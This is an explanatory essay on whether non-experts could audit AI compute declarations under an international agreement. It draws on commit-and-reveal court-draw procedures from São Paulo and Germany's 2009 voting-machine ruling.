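# Public auditability by non-technical parties as a standard for verifying compute declarations under an AI agreement

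## Background: audited court draws and declarations of AI compute

Courts with several judges often assign new cases at random, because a party who could choose the judge might be able to influence the verdict. If a computer makes the draw, the losing party sees only the result and cannot tell whether it was random or whether a clerk chose it. In 2020, researchers at the University of São Paulo published a procedure for court draws that addressed this doubt. One of their design goals was that anyone with an interest in the case could audit the draw from public information, even without technical training.

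A compute declaration is a statement by a state or company of which AI chips it holds, where they are, and what it used them for. For example, a company might declare that it used 3 × 10^24 arithmetic operations to train a certain model at a named data centre between two dates. Several proposals for international agreements on AI depend on such declarations, and rival governments would have good reason to doubt each other's. Under the São Paulo standard, a citizen of any country could check that figure without a security clearance or an engineering degree.

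Compute declarations differ from court draws in how much of the underlying process can be made public. A court can give outsiders everything that determined a draw's result by publishing the list of eligible judges, the random numbers and the rule that turns those numbers into a name. Training a model takes weeks in a guarded building, on equipment whose details the owner treats as a trade secret and the government may treat as a military secret. Nobody expects the owner or the government to publish everything about the process. The standard can therefore fit some parts of a declaration much better than others.

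The standard also has less legal weight than its wording might suggest. Engineers set it as a goal for their own design, and Brazilian law requires less. Article 930 of the country's 2015 Code of Civil Procedure obliges appeals courts to distribute cases with alternation, an electronic draw and publicity. It does not address whether a layperson can verify how the software chose a name. A closer legal parallel is the test that Germany's Federal Constitutional Court applied to voting machines in 2009.

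### What compute is, and why an agreement would count it

Training a large AI model comes down to an enormous number of additions and multiplications. Engineers call each one a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and the total over the whole run is the model's training compute. FLOP/s, with the "/s", is a speed: operations per second. (Writers often spell both of them "FLOPS", which causes a good deal of confusion.)

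Specialised chips do this arithmetic. Nvidia's H100, the usual reference chip, has a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP/s in the 16-bit number format common in training. Since chip models differ in speed, people who count them convert to H100-equivalents, so a chip with twice the H100's peak speed counts as two. The conversion only works for a stated number format. An H100 runs about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, and other chips gain more or less from the switch, so a declaration that omits the format could use whichever one gives a more favourable count.

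No chip sustains its peak speed through a real training run. Chips wait for data from memory and from one another, and runs halt when hardware fails. Utilisation is the share of peak speed that a run achieves, and something like 40 percent is common for a large one. Training compute is then a product of four quantities:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilisation × running time

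A thousand H100s at 40 percent utilisation perform 4 × 10^17 floating-point operations (FLOP) per second. At that rate they need 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days, to reach 10^24 FLOP. Ten times as many chips would reach 10^25 FLOP in the same time.

That many chips need a data centre, a building or campus that supplies them with electricity, cooling and fast network links. IT power is the electricity a data centre can supply to its computers, excluding cooling and other overheads. It matters for verification because it limits how many chips can run at once.

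A state may refuse to limit its own AI development if it cannot tell whether its rivals are limiting theirs, because it could fall behind (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025, *Verifying International Agreements on AI*). Compute is an attractive thing to limit because it is physical. Frontier training takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips from a concentrated supply chain. Better algorithms also drive AI progress, but they are harder to limit because they can be sent by email.

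Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a full treaty text on this basis in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that wants governments to halt the development of AI smarter than humans at every cognitive task. Their draft would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The draft would also ban keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents (about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025) together outside monitored facilities.

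By the formula above, sixteen H100s at 40 percent utilisation would need about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP, so the cap on unmonitored chips protects the outright ban rather well. The same chips would pass 10^22 FLOP in 18 days, so a small unmonitored cluster could quickly break the approval rule. For runs of that size, the rule would depend largely on the chip owner's honesty.

Scher and colleagues concede that a FLOP limit has a more basic weakness. Algorithms and training data keep improving, so 10^24 FLOP can train a more capable model each year. They propose restricting some AI research as well, but counting chips cannot show whether anyone is obeying that restriction. They also set the limit low enough that some existing models exceed it. By their figures, training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24. Baker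 and colleagues note more generally that verifying a technical rule, such as a ceiling on operations, leaves open whether the rule achieves its purpose. An audit can establish that a declaration is true without establishing that it makes anyone safer.

### What a declaration claims

A compute declaration looks like one statement, but it bundles together several claims that can fail independently.

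| Claim | One way it could be false |
|---|---|
| This site exists and has this capacity | The site can power four times as many chips as its owner states |
| These chips are here | Some of the listed chips are in another building, or in another country |
| This run used so many FLOP | The owner reports a run of 3 × 10^24 FLOP as 8 × 10^23, just under a limit |
| The chips did this work and no other | The owner logs a second training run as idle time or customer traffic |
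| There are no further sites or chips | A data centre is missing from the list |

Baker and colleagues split verification into two tasks: showing that the declared uses of large-scale compute comply with the rules, and showing that there are no undeclared uses. They use "large-scale" to mean thousands of AI chips running for several months, which excludes universities and small companies.

For declared uses, a verifier (a rival state, international body or member of the public) must establish that the trained models and their outputs were produced as claimed, and that the models, data and code have the properties the agreement requires. This includes checking the FLOP figure for a run.

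Undeclared uses of compute take two forms. First, a state could honestly list every data centre and chip but still run a forbidden training job at one of the listed sites. To rule this out, the verifier must account for all the work done at known data centres, which requires a reliable inventory of sites and chips. Second, a state could use a hidden data centre or a large collection of chips scattered across many places.

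How easily the public can audit a claim depends on whether it asserts presence or absence. One good photograph can largely settle the claim "this site exists". "No other work" and "no further sites" are claims of absence, and no photograph can show that a building does not exist somewhere else. The evidence for absence is a search that found nothing. Its value depends on how thorough the search was, which people without training find hard to judge.

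Baker and colleagues did not write with that person in mind. They identify six largely independent layers of verification that states could build:

- security features inside the chips
- taps on the network between chips
- sensors that record things like power use
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence work

A citizen could not operate any of these. Satellite images and open-source information, which a citizen can get, appear in their scheme only as less robust supplements. This is partly because they want verification to keep models, data and code confidential, a constraint that barely applies to a court drawing lots for a judge. They also expect that determined states could get around the chip features, taps and sensors until research on them has advanced substantially. Governments do not yet have a finished technical system either, which makes it more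 useful to know how much public evidence can verify.

### Negotiations as of December 2026

No binding agreement on compute exists between the United States and China or anywhere else. The two governments are discussing other AI issues.

The United States and China first held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and later that year Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva talks did not continue after the administration in Washington changed. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, this was mainly because the staff were generalist diplomats and security officials who lacked the backing of institutions with technical capacity and authority over frontier models.

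The Beijing summit between Presidents Trump and Xi in May 2026 led to a new dialogue on AI, which the White House calls the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The first session took place in September during a round of trade consultations, a Chinese Commerce Ministry spokesperson announced (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication*, 2026). Xi's state visit to the United States followed within days. In the official list of results, one of the eight items covers AI: the two sides establish an AI Dialogue on risks and benefits, plan the next exchange for November, and agree to set up a communication channel for AI incidents (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings*, 2026). None of the eight items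 concerns counting chips or inspecting data centres.

Describing the American agenda on November 10, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command of the technology, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The same report says that in September Trump was reluctant to add new guardrails for fear of losing the American lead. When the presidents met again in Shenzhen on November 19, Xi called for the two countries to prevent AI risks and keep AI under human control, as China's state news agency, Xinhua, reported in Russian in *Си Цзиньпин встретился с Д. Трампом в китайском городе Шэньчжэнь* (2026). The next day, Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump,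 Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

That goes further than the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But a promise about human involvement in military decisions contains no number to check, and a compute limit would be a much larger step. Asia Society expects a process of at least one to two years that produces technical channels between expert bodies, political oversight and some narrow confidence-building measures, rather than a single arms-control treaty. It expects the process to start with risks that both sides already recognise, such as cybersecurity and the misuse of biology.

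Researchers outside government have examined verification in more detail. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published by the Safe AI Forum on November 24, examines how the aims of an agreement could become concrete claims that the other side can check. It discusses three complementary approaches, oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. According to the paper, the mechanisms vary in maturity, and finding arrangements that both countries would accept will take more research and testing, with the authorities and industry involved.

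### Who receives compute figures today

Domestic law already requires some companies to count their training compute. Companies mostly report these figures to officials, and where they do not, the law may not require a figure.

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to keep technical documentation that includes the training compute, though many open-source models are exempt. The European Commission's guidelines use 10^23 FLOP as a rough threshold for counting a model as general-purpose. Providers must give the documentation to the Commission's AI Office or a national authority on request. Above 10^25 FLOP, the Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", and the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching that threshold or of learning that it will. The Act provides for a public list of models with systemic risk but not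 for publication of the documentation behind it, and it requires officials to protect trade secrets.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning. That is roughly what 100,000 H100s perform in a month at 40 percent utilisation. Large developers must publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model, but the law does not require them to state the training compute. If a developer treats a model as covered, a reader can infer that it crossed the threshold, but not by how much.

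Neither law requires a company to list its chips or their locations. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 came closer. It directed the Commerce Department to collect reports on training runs above 10^26 operations and on the existence, location and total computing power of large clusters, provisionally defined as those with a peak above 10^20 FLOP/s. Only the federal government would have received those reports, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

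## How a court draw is made checkable by anyone

Brazil's Supreme Court uses a computer to choose the rapporteur of each new case, the justice who prepares it and guides it through the court. Under the court's internal rules, the system should be public and interested parties should have access to its data. But the court had never disclosed how the software works, according to *A Fair, Traceable, Auditable and Participatory Randomization Tool for Legal Systems* by Silva, Simplicio and colleagues (2020), the paper that set out the São Paulo procedure. The court had rejected repeated requests for the specification and source code, mainly by citing an exception for industrial secrets in Brazil's freedom-of-information law.

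Silva and colleagues see no technical reason for the secrecy. For more than a century, cryptographers have advised against systems that are safe only while outsiders don't know how they work, an approach they call "security through obscurity". A sound design can be published without harm, while hiding a flawed one mostly helps insiders, who are best placed to exploit the flaw.

There were doubts inside the court too. Cármen Lúcia promised an external audit when she became its president, but it had not happened by January 2018, according to IHU (2018), a Brazilian university institute. When the court drew a new rapporteur for Lava Jato ("Car Wash"), a vast corruption investigation, she went to watch staff enter the data. That may have reassured her about the data, but it could not show her what the program did with them. The University of Brasília reviewed the system in 2018. *Sistema de sorteio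 justo, rastreável e auditável para aplicações legais* (Abeni and Lins, 2020), a student project at São Paulo, quotes the review's conclusion that the reviewers had no objection to releasing the source code but could not take their work far enough to vouch for the system's reliability.

### What the results alone could show

Outsiders who cannot see the software can still study its output. Marcondes, Peixoto and Stern (2018), in *Assessing randomness in case assignment*, obtained the court's data on 625,498 cases assigned between February 2008 and July 2017. The cases fell into 14 classes, such as habeas corpus petitions and challenges to the constitutionality of a law. For each class and day, the data gave the number of cases that went to each of the court's eleven seats.

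The court said that it lowered a seat's chance of getting a new case if the seat had already received many, but it did not say by how much. Marcondes and colleagues therefore estimated the effect with a multinomial logistic regression, a standard model for the probabilities of several competing outcomes. In their model, a seat's chance of getting the next case depended on the case's class and on the seat's share of earlier cases in that class. They then used the model to predict each seat's chance if all eleven seats had received equal shares of the earlier cases. If the draw was even-handed, these chances should be equal.

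In 13 of the 14 classes, the seats' chances in the draw differed by more than luck would explain. Many of the differences were too small to matter in practice, and no seat's chance reached 30 percent in any class. But in a few classes, including constitutional challenges, some seats had clearly better odds than others.

This is weak evidence of a rigged draw, because the court doesn't draw lots for every case. A case related to a pending one goes straight to the justice who has the pending case. The data did not separate these cases from the rest, so this rule alone might explain the whole pattern.

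Better data would remove that problem but not a more basic one, which Marcondes and colleagues acknowledge. Statistics on past assignments cannot show whether any individual case had a fair draw, and the losing party cares about its own case. A clerk who fixed one assignment a year among tens of thousands would leave no visible trace in the totals.

### What has changed since 2020

The court does not appear to have released the source code since then. Peixoto (2026), in *Saiba como é feito sorteio no STF que define o relator*, outlines the current rules. Staff first classify each case, and the president's office validates their work. The draw excludes the court's president, vacant seats, justices on long leave and those within 60 days of retirement. Justices with a larger backlog have a lower chance of selection, but a reader cannot use these rules to calculate any justice's chance on a given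 day.

The system also does not screen for personal ties. On 21 September 2026 it picked Justice Alexandre de Moraes as rapporteur of a case involving his wife. He withdrew the same day, and the case went back for a new draw. So the list of eligible names deserves as much scrutiny as the random number.

Some filings reach a justice without any draw. In October 2026 the court's president, Edson Fachin, made a rule to stop people who are not parties to a case from steering new requests to a chosen rapporteur (Jornal de Brasília, *Fachin atende a pedido de Kassio e cria regra para evitar escolha*, 2026). Court staff must now validate the assignment and the presidency must authorise it (Alcântara, *Fachin cria regra para evitar direcionamento de petições a ministros do STF*, 2026). The rule may well stop the abuse, but it adds a decision by officials rather than a step that outsiders can check.

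Another Brazilian court, the Superior Electoral Court (TSE), has been more open. *Distribuição PJe* (2024), a presentation by its technical staff on the court's case-distribution software, covers the weights, the calculation, a simplified version of the algorithm and the logs. This is a real improvement on secrecy, but anyone who wants to verify a particular assignment must still trust that the court ran the program it described.

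### Commit and reveal, step by step

Silva and colleagues removed the need to trust the court's computer by having people with opposed interests produce the random number together. They built on the computer scientist Manuel Blum's 1983 solution to the problem of tossing a coin by telephone. If one person tosses the coin and the other calls heads or tails, the tosser can lie about how it landed. In Blum's solution, both people fix their choices before either learns the other's.

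The organisers of a court draw begin by publishing a record with three main entries: an identifier, the list of candidates in an order that nobody can change later, and the names of the participants who will supply the randomness. The identifier consists of the case number and a counter, so the first draw in case 123.456-7 is 123.456-7#0. Suppose there are five eligible judges, numbered 0 to 4, and four participants: the prosecutor, the defence lawyer, the bar council and the court.

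Each participant secretly picks a number from 0 to 4, called a share, and generates a mask, a random number at least 128 binary digits long. The 2020 paper's formula also allows a share equal to the number of candidates, here 5, but that would have the same effect as 0 and so make one result more likely than the others. Silva and Simplicio's *Library Application for a Fair, Traceable, Auditable and Participatory Drawing Tool* gives the correct range.

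Next, the participant feeds the draw record, the mask and the share into a hash function, a public procedure that turns any data into a short string of fixed length. The same input always gives the same string, but nobody knows a practical way to work back from the string to the input, or to find two inputs that give the same string. *Randomization and Fair Judgment in Law and Science* (Stern, Simplicio and colleagues, 2020) compares the string to a fingerprint, which does not tell you whose it is on its own but is easy to check against a suspect's.

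The string is the participant's commitment. Without the mask, it would not hide the share, since anyone could hash the five possible shares and see which one matched. The mask creates more than 10^38 combinations to try for each share.

The participant then signs the commitment digitally and sends it to all the others. Signing requires a private key that only the signer holds, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A certificate links that public key to a named person or body, so the defence lawyer cannot later disown a commitment, and nobody else can forge one in the lawyer's name. The signed message includes the draw's identifier, so nobody can reuse an old commitment in a new draw.

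The participants reveal their shares and masks only after all four commitments have arrived with valid signatures. Anyone can then hash each participant's revealed values again and compare the result with that participant's commitment. If a participant changed a share in the meantime, the two would not match.

Say that the prosecutor reveals 3, the bar council 1, the court 4 and the defence lawyer 4. The total is 12. Dividing 12 by 5 leaves a remainder of 2, which mathematicians write as 12 mod 5 = 2, and judge 2 gets the case. In general:

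result = (sum of all shares) mod (number of candidates)

To audit the draw, an outsider checks the signatures, recomputes the hashes and repeats the sum. These checks use only the messages that the participants exchanged, so the auditor doesn't have to examine anyone's software or hardware. A schoolchild can do the addition, but the hashes and signatures need a computer program. The methods are public standards (SHA-256 and ECDSA in Silva and Simplicio's open-source version), and the auditor can use a program from someone other than the court. Saying that the audit needs "no technical background" is therefore accurate for the sum but somewhat overstates how easy the other checks are.

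A commitment shows only that a participant fixed a value at a certain point and did not change it afterwards. It does not show that the value was random or true, so a state could publish a valid commitment to a false count of its chips.

The Supreme Court receives 328 new cases on an average day, so running this for every case would take some organisation. Silva and colleagues offer a version in which the same participants settle many draws at once. Each participant chooses a share for every draw and uses the commitment for one draw as the mask for the next, so a single signed string at the end fixes all of that participant's shares. This works for bodies that can take part every day, such as the bar council, but less well for the lawyers in a particular case.

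### Why one honest participant is enough

Suppose the prosecutor, the bar council and the court are colluding, and their shares add up to 8. The defence lawyer rolls a fair die to choose a share and tells nobody the result.

| Defence lawyer's share | Total | Judge selected |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 3 |
| 1 | 9 | 4 |
| 2 | 10 | 0 |
| 3 | 11 | 1 |
| 4 | 12 | 2 |

Each judge appears exactly once in the last column, and the lawyer's five possible shares are equally likely, so each judge has a 1/5 chance. If the other three had chosen shares with a different total, the column would start at a different judge and run through the same cycle. They could choose a total that favours someone only if they knew the lawyer's share, which the commitment hides until their own shares are fixed.

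The lawyer has to choose a number at random, because people who think of one themselves tend to have favourites. Stern and colleagues suggest rolling ten-sided dice. In a demonstration of their software, five participants each entered a number of up to seven digits, and the numbers added up to 26,932,980. With ten million candidates, the remainder after dividing the sum by the number of candidates is its last seven digits, 6,932,980.

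A public ceremony cannot replace this kind of guarantee. Stern and colleagues recall that American officials held the draft lottery for the Vietnam War in full view, picking balls marked with birthdays from a transparent urn. Later analysis found a bias towards dates late in the year, whose balls had gone into the urn last. Watching the draw had not revealed the problem. By contrast, when participants add shares, one well-mixed share makes up for any number of badly mixed ones.

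The guarantee is strongest for the participants themselves. A defence lawyer who rolled a fair die and kept the result secret knows that the other three could not choose the total to suit themselves, however little the lawyer trusts them. A member of the public has to believe that at least one of the four was honest, which is easier when they include sworn opponents. (Rival states are sworn opponents too, which is why the same draw might serve to choose data centres for inspection.)

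### Draws with unequal chances

The Supreme Court gives busier justices a lower chance, and a fair procedure has to allow for such rules. Silva and colleagues do it by repeating names on the list. If four judges should have chances of 1/10, 2/10, 3/10 and 4/10, the list has ten entries:

A, B, B, C, C, C, D, D, D, D

The participants then choose shares from 0 to 9 and take the remainder after division by 10. If the chances have different denominators, the organisers first convert them to a common one. Chances of 1/6, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/3 become 2/12, 3/12, 3/12 and 4/12, which gives a list of twelve:

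A, A, B, B, B, C, C, C, D, D, D, D

Both lists printed in the 2020 paper have eleven entries. One has an extra D, which would raise that judge's chance from 4/10 to 5/11. The other is missing a C, which would lower that judge's chance from 1/4 to 2/11. These are surely misprints, but the same error in a real draw would change a judge's odds, and every hash and signature would still verify. An auditor therefore has to count the entries in the list as well as verify the sum. To judge whether the list is right, the auditor also needs the rule that turns caseloads into weights, which the Supreme Court has not published.

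### Collusion, servers and hidden repeats

If all the participants collude, they can agree on a judge, choose shares that give the right total, and publish a record that would pass any audit of the messages. Silva and colleagues therefore treat the choice of participants as critical and recommend including opposing parties, such as the prosecutor and the defence lawyer.

A dishonest server is a smaller danger. Participants might send their messages through a central server for convenience, and it cannot alter them without invalidating the signatures. But it could conspire with a participant who signs two different commitments, showing one to the other participants and the second to auditors, who would then calculate a different winner. Auditors should compare the server's record with what the participants themselves received. If they find two different commitments signed by the same participant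 for the same draw, they have proof that this participant cheated.

An organiser could also secretly rerun a draw if they disliked the result. Saa and Stern (2019) point out in *Auditable Blockchain Randomization Tool* that someone who can repeat a draw often enough can obtain any result. With commit-and-reveal, hiding a discarded draw would require every participant to keep quiet about it. The counter in the draw's identifier also helps, because anyone who sees a published record ending in #1 can ask what happened to #0.

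### The participant who refuses to reveal

Participants do not reveal at exactly the same moment. In the example, suppose the defence lawyer waits until the other three have revealed 3, 1 and 4. The lawyer adds the committed share of 4 and learns, before anyone else, that the case will go to judge 2. As Stern and colleagues write, it is then too late to change the share, because only the committed one will match the hash. However, the lawyer can still refuse to reveal it.

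Silva and colleagues class refusal as a denial-of-service attack, a way of stopping the draw, and note that everyone can see who is responsible. They suggest that the others might remove that participant and start again, but they do not discuss the effect on the odds, which is considerable.

Say that the lawyer wants to avoid judge 2. The draw picks judge 2 with a chance of 1/5. When it does, the lawyer refuses, and the other three hold a new draw in which judge 2 again has a chance of 1/5. Judge 2 gets the case only by coming up both times:

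1/5 × 1/5 = 1/25

If the lawyer instead has a favourite, the lawyer reveals only when the favourite wins. The favourite can then win in the original draw or, failing that, in the new one:

1/5 + (4/5 × 1/5) = 9/25

The chance of facing the unwanted judge has fallen from 20 percent to 4 percent, or the chance of getting the favourite has risen from 20 percent to 36 percent, even if the other three are all honest. If one of those three is an accomplice who refuses in the second draw, the chances become 1/125 and 61/125, or about 1 percent and 49 percent.

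Adding up the three shares already on the table would be worse than holding a new draw, because the lawyer could then choose between two known results, the total with the fourth share and the total without it. Any share other than 0 makes these two results different, so the lawyer could always avoid an unwanted judge.

| | Everyone reveals | New draw after a refusal | Old shares added up without the refuser |
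|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of an unwanted judge | 1/5 | 1/25 | 0 |
| Chance of a favourite | 1/5 | 9/25 | 2/5 |

The obvious remedy is for the court to fine the lawyer or demand a deposit in advance. The signed commitment and the missing share together prove that the lawyer took part but did not finish. However, the penalty has to exceed what a favorable judge is worth, which could be a great deal of money in a large case. The court would also have to deal with excuses, since a failed internet connection looks just like a refusal.

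A technical alternative is to let the draw finish even if one participant refuses to reveal. After committing, each participant could split the share and mask into encrypted pieces and distribute them, so that any three of the four participants can reconstruct what the fourth withholds. The drawback is that any three who collude can learn the result early.

### Randomness that no participant supplies

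The draw could also use a number from outside, so that no participant could refuse to supply one. A randomness beacon is a service that publishes a new random number at regular intervals. The court would announce beforehand that it will take, say, the beacon's value for noon on Friday and divide it by the number of candidates. Anyone could then check the result by looking up the value and doing the division.

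*Why Me?*, in *Communications of the ACM*, describes such a beacon, Random UChile, run by the University of Chile. Every 60 seconds it publishes a number 512 binary digits long, generated from special hardware and outside events, including Chilean earthquake data, the university's radio stream and selected Twitter posts. Each new value goes into a signed chain of hashes, so the operator cannot alter old values unnoticed. Chile's Comptroller General, who audits public officials and had been open to accusations of political persecution, developed a pilot that uses the beacon to choose whom to audit. The body that registers Chile's internet addresses was considering a similar pilot for assigning judges to disputes.

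A court could add the beacon's value to the participants' shares, provided the value is published after the deadline for revealing them. The defence lawyer would then have to decide whether to refuse before knowing who would win, so refusing would gain nothing. But the beacon's operator would now move last, and a corrupt operator who saw the shares could choose a value that gave the result they wanted. Adding values from several beacons (the American standards institute NIST and Brazil's Inmetro run compatible ones) helps only if the operators commit to their values in advance. Even then, the last operator to publish could refuse, as the lawyer did.

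Saa and Stern deal with the last mover by making the result slow to compute. They take their random number from Bitcoin's public ledger, to which competitors called miners add a block of transactions about every ten minutes. The number then goes through a verifiable delay function, a calculation that takes a set time even on a fast machine but is quick to check. A bribed miner could discard blocks that lead to a judge the briber doesn't want, but first has to find out which ones do, and meanwhile other miners may publish a block and collect the reward. By their calculation, a delay of about 1.4 times the average interval between blocks, or some 14 minutes, makes discarding blocks unprofitable whatever the bribe, as long as the miner controls less than half of the network's computing power. A layperson would have to take most of this argument on trust.

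Other designs spread the task over several institutions. In 2025, physicists at NIST and the University of Colorado Boulder generated random numbers by measuring pairs of entangled photons, as Science News' *There's no cheating this random number generator* reports. Three independent institutions kept linked hash chains of the process, so none of them could tamper with it unnoticed. The system ran more than 7,000 times over 40 days.

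The League of Entropy, an international group of organisations that includes the University of Chile, uses a protocol called drand to combine its members' contributions. Drand needs only a set number of members to produce each value, so a few refusals cannot stop it, but a coalition of that size could work out future values before everyone else. *Why Me?* is therefore too generous in describing the output as fair if even one member follows the rules.

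## What counts as a check by a person without technical training

Silva and colleagues wanted people without a technical background to be able to audit their draw, but they did not say which parts of the audit such a person must be able to do unaided. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court faced a similar question when two voters challenged the use of voting computers in a parliamentary election. Its judgment of 3 March 2009 applies only to German elections, but the court examined most of the substitutes for a public check that a government might offer under an AI agreement, including official tests, seals and published code.

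### The voting computers of 2005

In Germany's 2005 federal parliamentary election, about two million people in five states voted on machines from the Dutch company Nedap. Voters pressed keys on a panel laid out like a ballot paper and saw their entries on a small display. The machine stored the votes on a removable memory module, counted them at the end of the day and could print the totals. The module held the only record of the individual votes. Polling staff could see on a control unit that someone had voted, but not whether the machine had stored what that person entered.

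The government relied on several safeguards. The national metrology institute tested a sample machine, and the interior ministry approved the model. Nedap's machines came with a declaration that they were identical to the sample, and two manufacturer's seals protected the chips that held the software. The ministry refused to release the test reports because of Nedap's company secrets. Brazil's Supreme Court similarly cited industrial secrets when it withheld its source code.

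The Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, told the court about an examination of a similar Dutch model, which found that someone with a little technical knowledge and brief training could swap the software chips in under five minutes. The ministry answered that people could rig paper elections too. Nobody had evidence of tampering in 2005, and the court did not base its decision on the security flaws.

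### The rule and its reasons

The court held that citizens must be able to check the essential steps of voting and counting "reliably and without special expert knowledge". It derived this from three principles in the German constitution. Under the principle of democracy, voters hand state power to parliament at an election, so their trust in the result must be well founded. Public checks let them correct manipulation and refute unjustified suspicion. In a republic, elections are the joint concern of all citizens, so all citizens share the task of monitoring them. The rule of law requires that citizens can see what state bodies do.

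The judges also had a practical reason, which was that one altered program can change every vote on a machine, or on many machines at once, whereas rigging a paper election takes considerable effort and carries a high risk of discovery.

The constitutional reasons do not require the rule in an agreement between governments. According to Richter, Langer and colleagues, in *Verifizierbarkeit und Öffentlichkeitsgrundsatz bei elektronischen Wahlen*, the rule is less strict even within Germany when an election does not transfer state power to a parliament. Members of social insurance bodies normally vote by post, so laypeople need only be able to check the count. A private club can decide whether to allow lay checks at all. Negotiators of a compute agreement would likewise have a choice. The practical reasons also apply to such an agreement, since rival states need a way to refute unjustified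 suspicion, and one false figure in a declaration could hide a very large training run.

### Why tests, seals and source code were not enough

The official tests took place long before election day, and only specialists could judge them. The court thought that publishing the test reports or the source code would add little for the same reasons. A voter who had read the code would still not know whether the machine in the polling station was running it. The machines did display checksums, short values calculated from the software for comparison with the approved version. But as one of the complainants pointed out, the installed software calculated these values itself, so a manipulated program could simply display the expected ones. (An auditor of a court draw avoids this problem by computing the hashes on a separate computer.)

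Seals on the memory modules could protect the stored votes after the election, but a recount would read the same electronic votes, which nobody had been able to check when the machine recorded them. Staff could also compare the number of votes with the number of voters. Anyone can do that, but it would not reveal that a machine had moved votes from one party to another.

The ministry argued that these measures together gave very broad protection. The court replied that even a comprehensive set could not make up for the lack of a check by citizens. As Opitz-Talidou (2009) put it in *Unconstitutional use of electronic voting machines*, trust in a public authority's audit cannot replace trust in the voting procedure.

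A paper record would solve the problem. The machine could print each vote on a slip for the voter to read before confirming the vote, and the slip would then go into a box. Voters can check the slip because they know how they voted, and anyone can count slips. Voters would no longer have to trust the software, because a recount would expose a false total. The court also mentioned scanners and digital pens that record a vote marked on paper, and it left open whether other techniques could meet the rule.

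The judgment's strict rule effectively ended the use of voting machines in Germany. Voters had found the machines easy to use, and officials had needed fewer staff and polling stations, according to *The Constitutionality of Electronic Voting in Germany*, a case study by the US-based National Democratic Institute (NDI). NDI found no further moves to adopt machines that would comply. Online voting in German parliamentary elections was still legally impossible in 2024. Universities do use it, but *Nachvollziehbarkeit und Verifizierbarkeit von Online-Wahlen an Hochschulen* (Keller, 2024) concludes that the greatest difficulty is still making the technology and the results comprehensible to laypeople.

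### Exceptions and the secret ballot

The court allows exceptions where another constitutional interest justifies them. For example, it accepts postal voting because it lets more people take part, even though nobody can watch a postal voter fill in a ballot at home. Officials may also do some preparatory work on the results out of public view. Getting the result sooner does not justify an exception. Preventing counting mistakes doesn't either, since a machine with a paper record can also do that.

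The Bundestag had defended the machines partly by arguing that secret voting conflicts with public scrutiny. The court saw no conflict, because secrecy covers only the act of marking the ballot. The voter then puts the marked paper into the box in public, and the count is public too. Because ballots carry no names and are mixed in the box, people can read every one without learning who cast it.

An AI company could also be asked which facts it needs to keep secret. It has good reasons to protect its training data and code, but those reasons do not necessarily apply to the number of chips in a building. Mixing records to hide whose they are helps less here than in an election, because a data centre usually has a known owner. Anyone who reads the details of a training run there can guess whose run it was.

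The court let the 2005 result stand because nothing indicated that the machines had miscounted. Likewise, a compute declaration may be true even if the public cannot check it.

### Strict and delegated checks

Auditors of a court draw need a computer program for the hashes and signatures, and they rely on certificate authorities to confirm who owns each key. Whether this meets the German rule depends on whether citizens only need a checking tool that they can use without expertise, or must also understand the techniques behind it. *Verifiability in Electronic Voting* (Buchmann and Volkamer, 2009) raised this question.

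Under a strict definition, each person must be able to do the check without special knowledge, which makes it a public audit in the full sense. A delegated definition allows a check that requires expertise, as long as anyone can have an expert or program of their choice do it.

Richter and colleagues argue for the strict answer, although they expect cryptographic checks to control an election far better than paper voting does, even if every citizen made full use of the right to watch. Only experts could exercise that control, and the court wanted every citizen to have it. A layperson who runs a checking program and sees a green tick is in much the same position as the voter who looked at Nedap's display. Choosing an expert doesn't entirely solve this, because experts can disagree. If an American and a Chinese expert reached opposite conclusions about a declaration, most citizens would probably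 believe their own country's expert, just as they would have believed their own country without any check.

Stern and colleagues give a related reason in their discussion of courts, arguing that a justice system is resilient when it rests on a community that understands and takes part in it, rather than on blind faith in authority.

Henning, Budurushi and Volkamer (2014) argue in *Elektronische Wahlen durch Stimmzettelbelege?* that the court cannot consistently allow electronic voting while forbidding electronic checking. They would accept helper programs if voters can use them without mistakes and understand what the result means.

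They also describe how much work a complete check of a paper election would take. To be sure that nobody replaces their ballot, a voter would have to watch the box until the polls close and then watch the count. To check everyone else's ballots too, the voter would have to arrive when the polls open, and would still lose sight of the box while marking their own. Counting happens in many rooms, so nobody can watch all of it, and citizens who trust a national result already rely on other people's observations.

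Some electronic voting systems make it easier for voters to delegate the check. The voter receives an encrypted receipt, which a trusted person can compare with a public list without learning how the voter voted. Independent bodies can repeat the published calculations for every polling station as often as they like, as Henning, Demirel and Volkamer explain in *Öffentlichkeit vs. Verifizierbarkeit* (2012).

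A delegated check differs from the official certification that the court rejected as a substitute. In 2005 the state chose the expert, withheld the reports and had only a sample tested. In a delegated check, citizens choose the expert, and the data concern the actual result. Every expert can get the same data, so one who lies risks being exposed by another.

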